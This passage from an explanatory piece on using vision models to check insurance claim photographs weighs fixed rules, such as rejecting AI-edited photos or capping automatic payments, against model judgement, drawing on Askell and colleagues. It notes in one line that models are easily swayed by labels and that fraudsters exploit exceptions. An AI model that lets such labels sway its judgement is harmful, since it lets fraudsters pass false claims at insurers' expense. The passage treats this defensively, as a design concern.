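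| Does an AI edit overlap the dent? | A vision model, if the record gives the edited area |
| Did the collision cause the dent? | Other evidence, such as an inspection |

A developer could replace the last two questions with a rule that a program can check, such as rejecting every photograph whose record mentions an AI edit. That rule would be predictable, but it would wrongly reject a photograph from a customer who had only removed a passer-by from the background. A fixed limit on automatic payments reduces the loss from each false claim, but people who learn the limit can keep their false claims below it.

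Askell and colleagues generally prefer a model's judgement to fixed rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But they think firm rules make most sense when mistakes are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Signature checks and payment limits fit these criteria well, since models have proved easy to sway with labels and a fraudster gains from every exception. Judging whether an edited background matters to a claim fits them much less well, and a model that can see the whole photograph will often do that better than a fixed rule.
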